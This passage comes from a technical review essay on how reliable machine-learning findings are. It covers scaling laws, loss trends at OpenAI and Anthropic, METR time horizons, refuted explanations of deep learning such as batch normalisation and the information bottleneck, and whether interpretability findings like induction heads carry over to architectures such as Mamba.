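The effects of data are harder to isolate, because models trained on different text can't be compared by the loss each reaches on its own text. Patel and Han instead tested their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of text, and trained models on combinations of the two. By 2025, better data had reduced the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes had reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, and adding them explained 88 percent of the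 variation in scores.

The effect of such a gain on a scaling law is easy to work out. If new data makes each unit of computation worth k old units, then

A · (kC)^(−α) = (A · k^(−α)) · C^(−α)

The coefficient falls and the exponent stays the same. With k = 12 and the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, the coefficient falls by about 12 percent. A curve fitted to models trained on 2019 data would predict too high a loss at every budget but still have the right slope.

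That holds only if k is the same at every scale, and Patel and Han give reasons to doubt it. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, and Chinchilla used nearly 60,000 times as many. Small models have little capacity, so careful filtering helps them a lot, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. Many of the changes to recipes since 2019 were also meant to stop very large runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments miss. If the value of better data shrinks as models grow, the exponent changes as well as the coefficient. The qualitative finding that data matters more than design might not hold for the largest models either.

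### From loss to test scores

A scaling law for loss helps people who use language models only if lower loss improves what a model can do in some regular way. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at existing results for 46 tasks and found that performance scaled predictably on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and fell, showed no clear trend, or got worse as loss improved. Ordinary changes to an experiment could also alter the pattern. For instance, changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets came out better.

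This is a more basic failure than a wrong exponent. The form of the trend was wrong on most of the tasks. Where scores got worse, the direction was wrong too, so even the weak claim that "a model that predicts text better will do better on this task" did not hold for every task.

In December 2025 researchers at Apple replied that much of the trouble came from predicting in two stages, first loss from computation and then scores from loss, which lets errors accumulate. They instead predicted scores directly from computation. With a fixed number of tokens per weight, the negative logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks fell as a power of computation. To use invented numbers, if this quantity starts at 1 and halves each time computation grows by some fixed factor, accuracy rises from 37 percent to 61, 78 and then 88 percent. The researchers tested their equations on models with up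 to 17 billion weights and found that the equations extrapolated better than the two-stage method.

The two results are compatible. The Apple team chose well-known benchmarks and fixed a condition that earlier experiments had let vary, so they showed that the form holds for some tasks but not that it holds for most. A developer who wants to predict how well a model will do on a new task still has to find out whether the form holds for it, and may not be able to until larger models exist.

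### A law in computation and a trend over time

A scaling law relates loss to something developers can set, such as model size. Many of the best-known graphs in AI instead plot progress against time, which they can't control. These trends combine the effects of how much developers spent, what they discovered, and when they chose to release their models.

A trend can therefore break while every law still holds. For example, if a company used to multiply its computation by ten every two years and now does so every year, it will progress twice as fast under the same law. The laws can also change while the trend still looks smooth, if a new method begins to help just as an old one stops helping.

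At the leading companies, a later release date also no longer implies more training computation. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of figures that Anthropic published in December 2026, reports that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, some of them far less. Jared Kaplan, who led the scaling-law study of 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that algorithms had improved so fast that total computation had become a much poorer guide to a model's ability than the model's loss. The coefficient in the equation now changes so quickly that a law fitted to last year's models is of little use for predicting how good next year's will be with a given amount of computation.

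### The break in OpenAI's losses

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published a record of its language models' losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and argued that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI. A language model's loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). The test text came from OpenAI's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761. The typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean) therefore rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

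Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

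The trend's direction held, since loss kept falling, but its rate and its single straight-line form did not. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a scaling law also failed, because the record gives dates but not the amount of computation used. Raschka asked for the same graph with training computation on the horizontal axis. Under an ordinary scaling law, the fall in loss would slow if the computation budget grew steadily, because each further multiple of computation removes less loss than the last. So either OpenAI's computation grew much faster than before, or its methods improved enough to change the law's constants.

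A less dramatic explanation is that the earlier years were unusually slow. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research, and the line bends at about that time. gw called this explanation the null hypothesis that others had to beat, but did not claim to have proved it.

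The loss figures fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that GPT-5.2, from the end of 2025, scored about the same as GPT-4, from early 2023. Much of the earlier decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so "0.022 a year" is partly an average of one drop and a long plateau. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.15 in a little under four years, or roughly 0.04 a year. If OpenAI was only catching up, its loss should soon fall at about that pace again. Another year at the 2026 rate would bring the loss down to about 0.6, which would be hard to explain as catching up.

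Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan (2026) published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in reply to Pachocki, provide a partial check. They were measured on different text from OpenAI's, so only the rates of change can be compared. According to 机器之心, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and then to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November. It fell by about 0.020 a year before April 2026 and 0.043 a year after, roughly twice as fast. The speed-up is smaller if only released models count, because the best of them, Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that part of the contrast comes from OpenAI's flat years. Anthropic had no long plateau and its break is much smaller, which supports gw's explanation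 for some of the speed-up but probably not all of it.

The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz mentioned a concern that the figures aren't corrected for a change of tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, the loss per token is 0.90 for a model whose tokeniser cuts the passage into 100 tokens and 1.00 for one whose tokeniser cuts it into 90. An uncorrected change could have hidden progress around 2024 and made the early years look flatter than they were. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the graph might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but thought it possible, since OpenAI admits that the test set is small.

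### Why the capability indices did not bend

If loss measures something close to intelligence, a sevenfold speed-up should be visible in what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR has a similar index. Neither index shows a break when OpenAI's losses do.

Loss had already become only loosely related to these scores. 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1, and 0.902 for o3. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the index, gives them 129, 143 and 147 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but only 138 points. The claim "the model with the lower loss is more capable" is near the bottom of the ladder, and it is false of GPT-4.5 and o3. This is because o1 and o3 had extensive reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason at length before it answers, and loss measures the model before that stage. Raschka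 still found it striking how well loss tracks real-world performance, and it may well do so among models with similar later training.

On 5 December 2026 three METR researchers suggested how this could explain the missing break. As Techkoll reports, they think models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Benchmarks let models write many tokens, so a model can improve its scores by using them better, even if its loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have relied on lower loss and better use of tokens to different degrees at different times. In an invented example, an index rises by 14 points a year, 1 from lower loss and 13 from better use of tokens. If the split later becomes 7 and 7, progress in loss has sped up sevenfold, but the index still rises by 14 points a year.

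METR published this as a possible explanation in a research note, which gets less review than its reports. The explanation works only if one source of progress slows down at about the time the other speeds up. That could happen if OpenAI moved people and computation from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but otherwise the timing would be quite a coincidence.

### Two revisions of the pace of progress

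METR is better known for a trend of its own. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. A horizon that starts at h₀ and doubles every d months follows

h = h₀ · 2^(t/d)

where t is the time in months. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it estimated that d was about 7 months, so that horizons grew 3.3 times a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on a later update, reports a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 onwards, or roughly tenfold growth each year. METR's original report had mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence then consisted of six models. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

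Growth still appears exponential, but the estimated rate was wrong by a factor of two, and that error compounds over time. Starting from one hour in March 2025, doubling every 7 months gives a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026, while doubling every 3.6 months gives about 47. Kinniment and colleagues report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The comparison is rough because they used new and harder tasks, but the 7-month estimate was much too slow.

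METR's doubling time was robust to a change in the analysis, but the 7-month figure did not hold when new models arrived. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In the equation, if every task really takes people twice as long as METR thought, h₀ doubles and d stays the same. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which the available data can't test.

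The exponential form depends partly on the choice of unit too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons would rise quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range even if models' underlying ability improved at a constant pace. This can't easily explain the fast growth since March 2025, because the best models' horizons had already reached an hour by then.

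The trend in Epoch's index also changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted the performance of later models. Progress had clearly accelerated on three of the measures: the index, METR's time horizon, and a set of mathematics tests. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall, but other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well. The results therefore establish that progress accelerated, but not which curve it followed. The choice of curve matters a great deal for forecasts, because one of the eight, the hyperbola, reaches infinity on a definite date.

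The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML tests how well models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, although there was also little early data. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. So even the qualitative claim that AI progress accelerated after 2024 may apply only to some kinds of task.

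The break also looks different when companies are considered separately. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, pointed out that only OpenAI's progress sped up in 2024. Because OpenAI then led the field, its trend became the industry's trend. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. nostalgebraist suggests that this was the same advance in reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. Others attribute it to AI agents that help with Anthropic's research. A company can adopt a new training method only once, so under the first explanation Anthropic's progress should settle at the faster rate. Under the second, it could speed up again as the agents improve.

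## Qualitative explanations of deep learning that failed

An explanation of why something works is harder to check than a fitted curve, which anyone can test against new measurements. Researchers may repeat a wrong explanation for years because the effect it explains is real. This happened in the 2010s with three well-known qualitative explanations of deep learning. Critics undermined all three with experiments on the kinds of network already in use, so the failures had little to do with rapid change in the field.

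### Batch normalisation and steady inputs

Networks usually train on small batches of examples. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015), adds a step that rescales each neuron's values across the batch:

new value = γ · (value − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation) + β

Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights. Suppose a neuron's values for four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their standard deviation is about 2.24. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, before γ and β are applied. If earlier layers then change and the neuron's values rise to 12, 14, 16 and 18, the rescaled values stay the same.

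With batch normalisation, a leading image classifier reached its previous accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the speedup to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which also change during training, so it has to keep adjusting to new inputs. Batch normalisation was supposed to help by holding the mean and spread of those inputs steady.

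By 2018 batch normalisation was standard and its paper had more than 6,000 citations. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues then tested the explanation directly in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained an image network with batch normalisation and added random noise after each normalising step, changing the noise's mean and spread at every training step. This made the next layer's inputs less steady than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised one without noise, and much better than the network without normalisation. The same amount of noise stopped the network without normalisation from training at all.

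The steadiness of the mean and spread may be a poor measure of internal covariate shift. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers before it are updated, which is closer to the original idea. Batch normalisation often increased this change. In a simplified network of 25 linear layers, the gradient barely changed without normalisation. With normalisation, the gradients before and after the update were nearly unrelated, but the network still trained far better.

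Their own explanation is that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. The gradient then stays accurate over a longer distance, so training can take larger steps. Early in training, gradients along a step were up to about a hundred times more predictable with normalisation than without. Other ways of rescaling the values also smoothed the loss and sped up training, even though the layers' inputs shifted more than they did with no rescaling. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for the original explanation. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) agrees that the original explanation is doubtful but offers a different one, suggesting that part of the benefit may come from separating the length of a weight vector from its direction.

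Ioffe and Szegedy's more modest claims, that the method speeds up training and allows higher learning rates, have held up.

### Generalisation by compression

A network generalises if it does well on examples it did not train on. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) that networks do this by forgetting details of their inputs. They measured the mutual information between a layer and the input, which is the number of bits that the layer's activity reveals about which input the network received. Their main network had 4,096 equally likely inputs, so a layer that identified the input exactly would carry 12 bits, and one that only narrowed it down to two would carry 11.

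Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby saw two phases in training. During a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about the correct answer. During a much longer compression phase, the layers lost information about the input. The researchers thought random noise in the training algorithm caused this loss and that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting". They had studied a very small network, with hidden layers of 12 neurons or fewer, but expected the phases to be even sharper in larger ones.

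Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the original code and saw the same two phases. The original network's activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's combined input into its output, was tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1. When they replaced it with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared. ReLU was already more common in practice.

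The reason lies partly in how Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured the information. A neuron's activation can take any value in a range, so in a network without noise it generally carries infinite information about a continuous input. To get a finite number, they sorted activations into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, which are not part of the network itself. Saxe and colleagues calculated the effect of this binning on a single tanh neuron with one incoming weight and a normally distributed input. With a weight of 0.1, the binned activation carries about 2.6 bits. With a weight of 1, the values spread over all the bins and it carries about 4.9 bits. With a weight of 100, nearly every value lands in one of the two end bins, and it carries little more than 1 bit. Weights grow during training, so the measured information rises and then falls.

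Saxe and colleagues also found networks that generalised without compressing and networks that compressed without generalising. Compression appeared even when they used all the data in every training step, which removes the noise that was supposed to cause it. Their results did support a weaker version of the idea. When some inputs were irrelevant to the task, the network lost information about them, but it did so while fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

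Later results were mixed. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard convolutional networks, even with tanh. However, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several studies that found one, some with ReLU. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression after fitting, and the first compression it found came while the loss was falling fast.

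The idea was later partly revived. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) measured information in the OLMo2 language models at many points during training. The 7- and 32-billion-weight models first gained information about the text to come, then slowly lost information about their input, much as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had described. The 1-billion-weight model never compressed properly. Across 47 open models, those that kept more predictive information per bit of input information tended to score better on benchmarks (correlation 0.52).

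This is good evidence that something like the two phases occurs in some large models. It doesn't show that the original explanation is correct, because models that compress well may score better because of differences in their data, size or training. The measurement also still depends on a scheme from outside the network, since Conklin and colleagues assign each activation to a set of randomly chosen directions. They say they are estimating a quantity useful for comparisons, not the true information content.

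### Limited capacity

The oldest of the three explanations came with theorems. Statistical learning theory measures the capacity of a class of models, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit any data at all. Its central results have the form

error on new data ≤ error on training data + a term that grows with capacity and shrinks with more data

If a model from a low-capacity class fits its training data, it has probably found a real pattern. Neural networks have too many weights for counting them to give a useful bound. Many researchers still expected to find that the networks' capacity was limited in some other way, perhaps because the training algorithm reaches only a small part of the functions a network could express.

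In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labeled a truck, and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

| Network | Weights | Accuracy on new images, true labels | Accuracy on training images, random labels | Accuracy on new images, random labels |
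|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10 percent accuracy. The networks had memorised tens of thousands of meaningless labels. A larger Inception network learned 95 percent of more than a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

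Inception's accuracy was 14 points lower on new images than on training images when it was trained with true labels, and 90 points lower when it was trained with random labels. The network and the training algorithm were the same, so an explanation that mentions only those can't account for the difference. The usual ways of restraining a network, such as weight decay, don't explain it either. The figures in the table come from runs without weight decay or image augmentation, and adding both raised Inception's accuracy on new images only from 85.8 to 89.1 percent.

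The theorems are still true, but the claim that low capacity explains why networks generalise failed. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a guarantee that covers every possible source of data requires low capacity. A network can do well on photographs without such a guarantee.

The usual replacement explanation is that many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and training tends to pick a simple one. Sterkenburg and colleagues think this explanation has a gap, because the old theorems were about the simplicity of a whole class of models and they know of no comparable theorem for a single model. Simplicity also depends on how one describes a model. For example, the curves sin(αx) have only one adjustable number, yet as a class they have infinite capacity. Saying that simple models predict well is therefore an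 assumption about the data, and calling it Occam's razor makes it look like a principle. If they are right, researchers have replaced one qualitative explanation with another that nobody has properly justified.

### Did it kill deep learning theory?

People were still arguing over Zhang's result in 2026. In an essay from April of that year, narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the writer recalled that the table of results had "rocked the field of deep learning theory". By "deep learning theory" the writer meant the attempt to extend statistical learning theory to neural networks and derive bounds that would explain how they behave in practice. The sequel, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, covers attempts to rescue the programme with bounds that take the data into account. It treats a 2019 paper by Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter as the end of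 the programme. That paper argued that bounds of the usual type may be unable to explain generalisation at all.

"Killed" seems fair for that programme but too strong for the whole field. Sterkenburg and colleagues mention newer bounds that are informative for real networks. These are tight only if the models that fit the data can be compressed, so they too rely on an assumption about the data. Other theorists have stopped seeking such guarantees. Work on very wide networks produced a useful rule for tuning the learning rate on a small network and reusing it on a much wider one, but the rule doesn't explain why either network generalises.

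Simon and colleagues expect progress of this second kind. They want a theory that describes important properties and statistics of training and of trained networks. According to *Quick Paper Review*, a response to their paper, they answer the objection that theory is still very far from explaining language models by saying that local theories might explain parts of a model's behaviour at different scales. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what a theory has to do. Someone who wants to know why networks generalise can accept every success Simon and colleagues list and still think the main question is open.

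### The signal of structure

Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure" as a safeguard for qualitative research. It is a pattern too intricate to be noise that could only have come from the object being studied, even if nobody understands the pattern yet. They compare it to statistical significance, except that the researcher has no hypothesis in advance.

Olah and Jermyn's clearest example is cells. Robert Hooke's drawings from the 1660s show rows of small compartments that no flaw in a lens could produce. The drawings would be convincing even if Hooke had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting things and never mentioned them. Olah and Jermyn say the same of the weights that connect curve detectors in InceptionV1, which form a pattern too complex to be noise, however one interprets it.

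A saliency map is a picture meant to show which parts of an image mattered most to a network's answer. Some methods produce detailed maps, but the detail comes mostly from the original photograph, so we can learn little about the network from it.

This test would have done little to prevent the three failures. Batch normalisation offered no intricate pattern to judge, since the faster training was obvious and the explanation came from reasoning about what layers need. Plotting a layer's inputs during training would have helped a little. When Santurkar and colleagues did this, they saw that the inputs were hardly steadier with normalisation than without. The capacity explanation came from theorems, so the test doesn't apply to it either.

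Compression is the one case where the test might have helped. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby averaged over 50 networks with different random starting weights, and the curves were far too regular to be noise. But part of their shape came from the bins, much as the detail in a saliency map comes from the photograph. A researcher who took the warning seriously would have asked how much the bins contributed. Answering that still took a calculation and a change of activation function, and the pattern turned out to be only partly an artefact, because tanh neurons do move towards their limits during training.

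The signal of structure is evidence that a pattern exists, which is all Olah and Jermyn claim for it. Saying what causes the pattern is a separate and much stronger claim. Hooke, for example, saw cells nearly two centuries before biologists concluded that all living things consist of them. In the three failures, the facts to be explained have survived. Batch normalisation still speeds up training, tanh networks still show two phases when one bins their activations, and large networks still generalise. The explanations failed when researchers changed the supposed cause, or something that cause was supposed not to depend on, and observed the result. The best argument for curve detectors also relied on an experiment of this kind, in which researchers set the weights by hand.

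### Explaining things that rarely happen

Even a correct explanation may be worth little if what it explains rarely occurs. Jeffares and van der Schaar make this criticism of three popular topics: lottery tickets, grokking, and double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises, then falls again as the network grows. They counted 149 papers at one 2024 conference that mentioned at least one of these topics.

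They argue that none of the three matters much in practice. Double descent generally doesn't show up in scaling studies of language models, probably because ordinary training methods suppress it. Researchers have seen grokking mostly on small artificial datasets, or in networks that started with unusually large weights. As of 2025, attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed. Jonathan Frankle, who first proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, has said that people should no longer research it.

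An explanation of grokking in a tiny network could be durable, in that it stays true of that network forever, without helping anyone who trains a different one. Jeffares and van der Schaar therefore distinguish narrow explanations that fit one odd result from broad theories that also predict something elsewhere. They don't want researchers to abandon odd results. Double descent, for example, led people to reconsider the belief that making a model larger must eventually make it worse, and work on grokking exposed a numerical fault in a common part of neural networks and led to a more stable version of it.

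One objection is that nobody can tell in advance which results will prove useful. The reply is that a noisy guess is still better than a random one. Zhang's experiment shows how hard it can be to guess, since no developer would want to train a network on random labels. The experiment was valuable because it showed that a prediction of a theory about all networks was wrong.

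## Whether findings about network internals carry over to new architectures

The explanations in the previous section failed on the kinds of network they were meant for. The main claims about what networks contain have done better on the kinds they were developed on, so other architectures are a harder test. Interpretability research rests largely on four such claims: features are directions, networks store them in superposition, parts of a network form recognisable circuits, and different networks learn similar features. Some of this research began with convolutional networks, but Barez and colleagues point out that researchers have developed and tested most of today's methods on transformers.

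### Features as directions

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread a concept over many neurons. The linear representation hypothesis is a more exact, modern claim that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction φ in the space of a layer's activations, which form a list of numbers, h. The product φ · h measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h makes the network behave as if the concept were more strongly present. If φ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), then φ · h = 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, and adding 2φ to h raises this to 4.6. A tool that reads a direction is called a probe, and adding the direction is called steering.

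In its strong version, the hypothesis covers all concepts, and this is almost certainly false. Among the counterexamples that Barez and colleagues cite is work by Joshua Engels and others, who found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose that Monday is at 0 degrees and each later day is a seventh of a turn further on. Along a direction that points at Monday, the days then have these values:

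| Days | Value along the direction |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

A probe along this direction can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, and reliably separating all seven days requires a second direction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest that this kind of structure also explains why probes trained on different data can find different directions for one concept. Each probe may capture only part of a concept that spans several dimensions.

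The weak claim that networks represent some concepts as directions has plenty of support but rules out little. To be useful in a new architecture, a direction should let researchers both read the concept and steer the model, on inputs they didn't use to find the direction. This standard is hard to meet even within one model, since Barez and colleagues report that steering directions often work less well on related tasks. Researchers have adapted steering to state-space models such as Mamba and RWKV, with varying success.

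### More features than dimensions

A layer with 768 dimensions can hold only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Two random directions in such a layer typically overlap by about 1/√768, or 0.036, so a probe for one feature picks up about 4 percent of another feature's strength. If other features of equal strength are active, the errors partly cancel, typically adding up to about 8 percent with five features and 25 percent with 50. Superposition is therefore practical only when few features are active at once.

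Elhage and colleagues showed in tiny networks that superposition can happen. To confirm it in a language model, researchers would have to show that a layer has more features than dimensions and that the network uses them. The usual evidence doesn't show this because, according to Barez and colleagues, methods such as sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The researcher also chooses how many features to look for, so an autoencoder with 12,288 features doesn't show that the layer contains that many.

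Barez and colleagues list superposition in the running summary of a state-space model as an open question. They don't consider superposition inevitable, because designers can limit how many neurons help represent any one feature. The claim that networks use superposition therefore depends on how developers design them, which makes it less secure than Carnot's limit on the efficiency of engines. Some theorists use superposition to explain the exponents of scaling laws.

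### How an induction head works

The best-known circuit in language models completes repeated sequences. Researchers at Anthropic described it in 2021 and 2022. Suppose that a text begins "Ada Kern opened the door" and later mentions "Ada" again. The circuit predicts "Kern" in three steps, treating each word as one token:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Kern" now also contains the information "the token before this was Ada".
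2. In a later layer, at the second "Ada", the induction head directs its attention to positions that contain this information, and so to "Kern".
3. The induction head copies "Kern" forward, which makes it a more probable next token.

The circuit needs two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. It works for names that did not appear in the training data because it matches tokens regardless of their meaning.

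Mamba has no attention heads, so this description can't be literally true of it, but other parts may still do the same job. In *Towards Universality* (2024), Wang and colleagues reported that Mamba has an induction circuit with much the same structure as a transformer's, though it writes information about a token into its running summary one position late. So Mamba divides the task into the same two steps but uses different parts to perform them.

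### Five ways for two mechanisms to match

Whether Mamba "has induction heads" depends on what counts as the same mechanism. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five axes along which a claim about a mechanism might generalise, and argues that induction heads do well on four.

| Axis | Two mechanisms match if they | Induction heads in transformers |
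|---|---|---|
| Function | do the same job | Present in models of various sizes |
| Position | are at the same depth, absolute or relative | Similar relative depth |
| Development | appear at a similar point in training | Similar course |
| Relations | interact with the same kinds of parts | All depend on a previous-token head |
| Configuration | occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations | Not established |

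Trott tested two of these axes on Pythia, a family of open transformers made for research. The test covered four model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with nine training runs per size, each using a different random seed. At 16 points in training, Trott measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token, which is the token a previous-token head attends to.

Such heads appeared in models of every size after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95 percent of the variation, although larger models started slightly earlier and reached a higher peak. The heads' positions were much less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others.

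This result doesn't fit a simple rule that quantitative findings are fragile. The figure of about 2 billion tokens held roughly across a 29-fold range of model sizes, while the location "in layer 3" could fail when only the random seed changed. But the range of conditions was narrow, because all the models had the same basic architecture and training data. A different optimiser might well change the timing. The curves are regular enough to count as what Olah and Jermyn call a signal of structure, but Trott did not test what the heads contribute to the model's predictions.

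### Circuits that fail after a change of wording

A circuit found for one task may not even carry over to other examples of that task in the same model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote several versions of four simple tasks, changing details such as the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned. They found a circuit for each version in up to three transformers, then tested it on the other versions. They scored each circuit by

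faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1.

| Task | Both circuits carry over | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Add two numbers | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Say which object is in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
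| Work out who receives something ("John gave an apple to") | 3 | 14 | 4 |

Circuits carried over every time only for the task that induction heads perform, which had just three versions. Overall, both circuits carried over in 43 of 136 pairs. The test counted any loss beyond random noise as a failure, but some losses were large. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

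A high score also doesn't prove that a circuit is a single mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition with the box task, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but it combined parts of the separate circuits for the two tasks. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition.

These results make it hard to say what researchers should look for in another architecture. If the circuit that identifies who receives the apple depends on how the sentence is phrased, then even the original model may not have a single circuit for this task.

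### Matching features in Mamba and Pythia

Comparisons of features seem to tell a much happier story. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, ran a Mamba model with 130 million weights and a Pythia model with 70 million on the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They used sparse autoencoders to extract 12,288 features from the middle of Mamba and 32,768 from the middle of Pythia. For each Mamba feature, they looked for the Pythia feature that was active on the most similar set of tokens, using the Jaccard score:

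J = tokens on which both features are active / tokens on which at least one is active

They classed 12,285 of the 12,288 Mamba features, or 99.98 percent, as aligned with a feature in Pythia.

That figure depends on counting a score of 0.35 as aligned, a threshold the researchers set after seeing that the best matches ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means they share about 52 percent of their tokens, and even 0.411 means only 58 percent. Most "aligned" features therefore match on about half their tokens, and almost none are close to identical.

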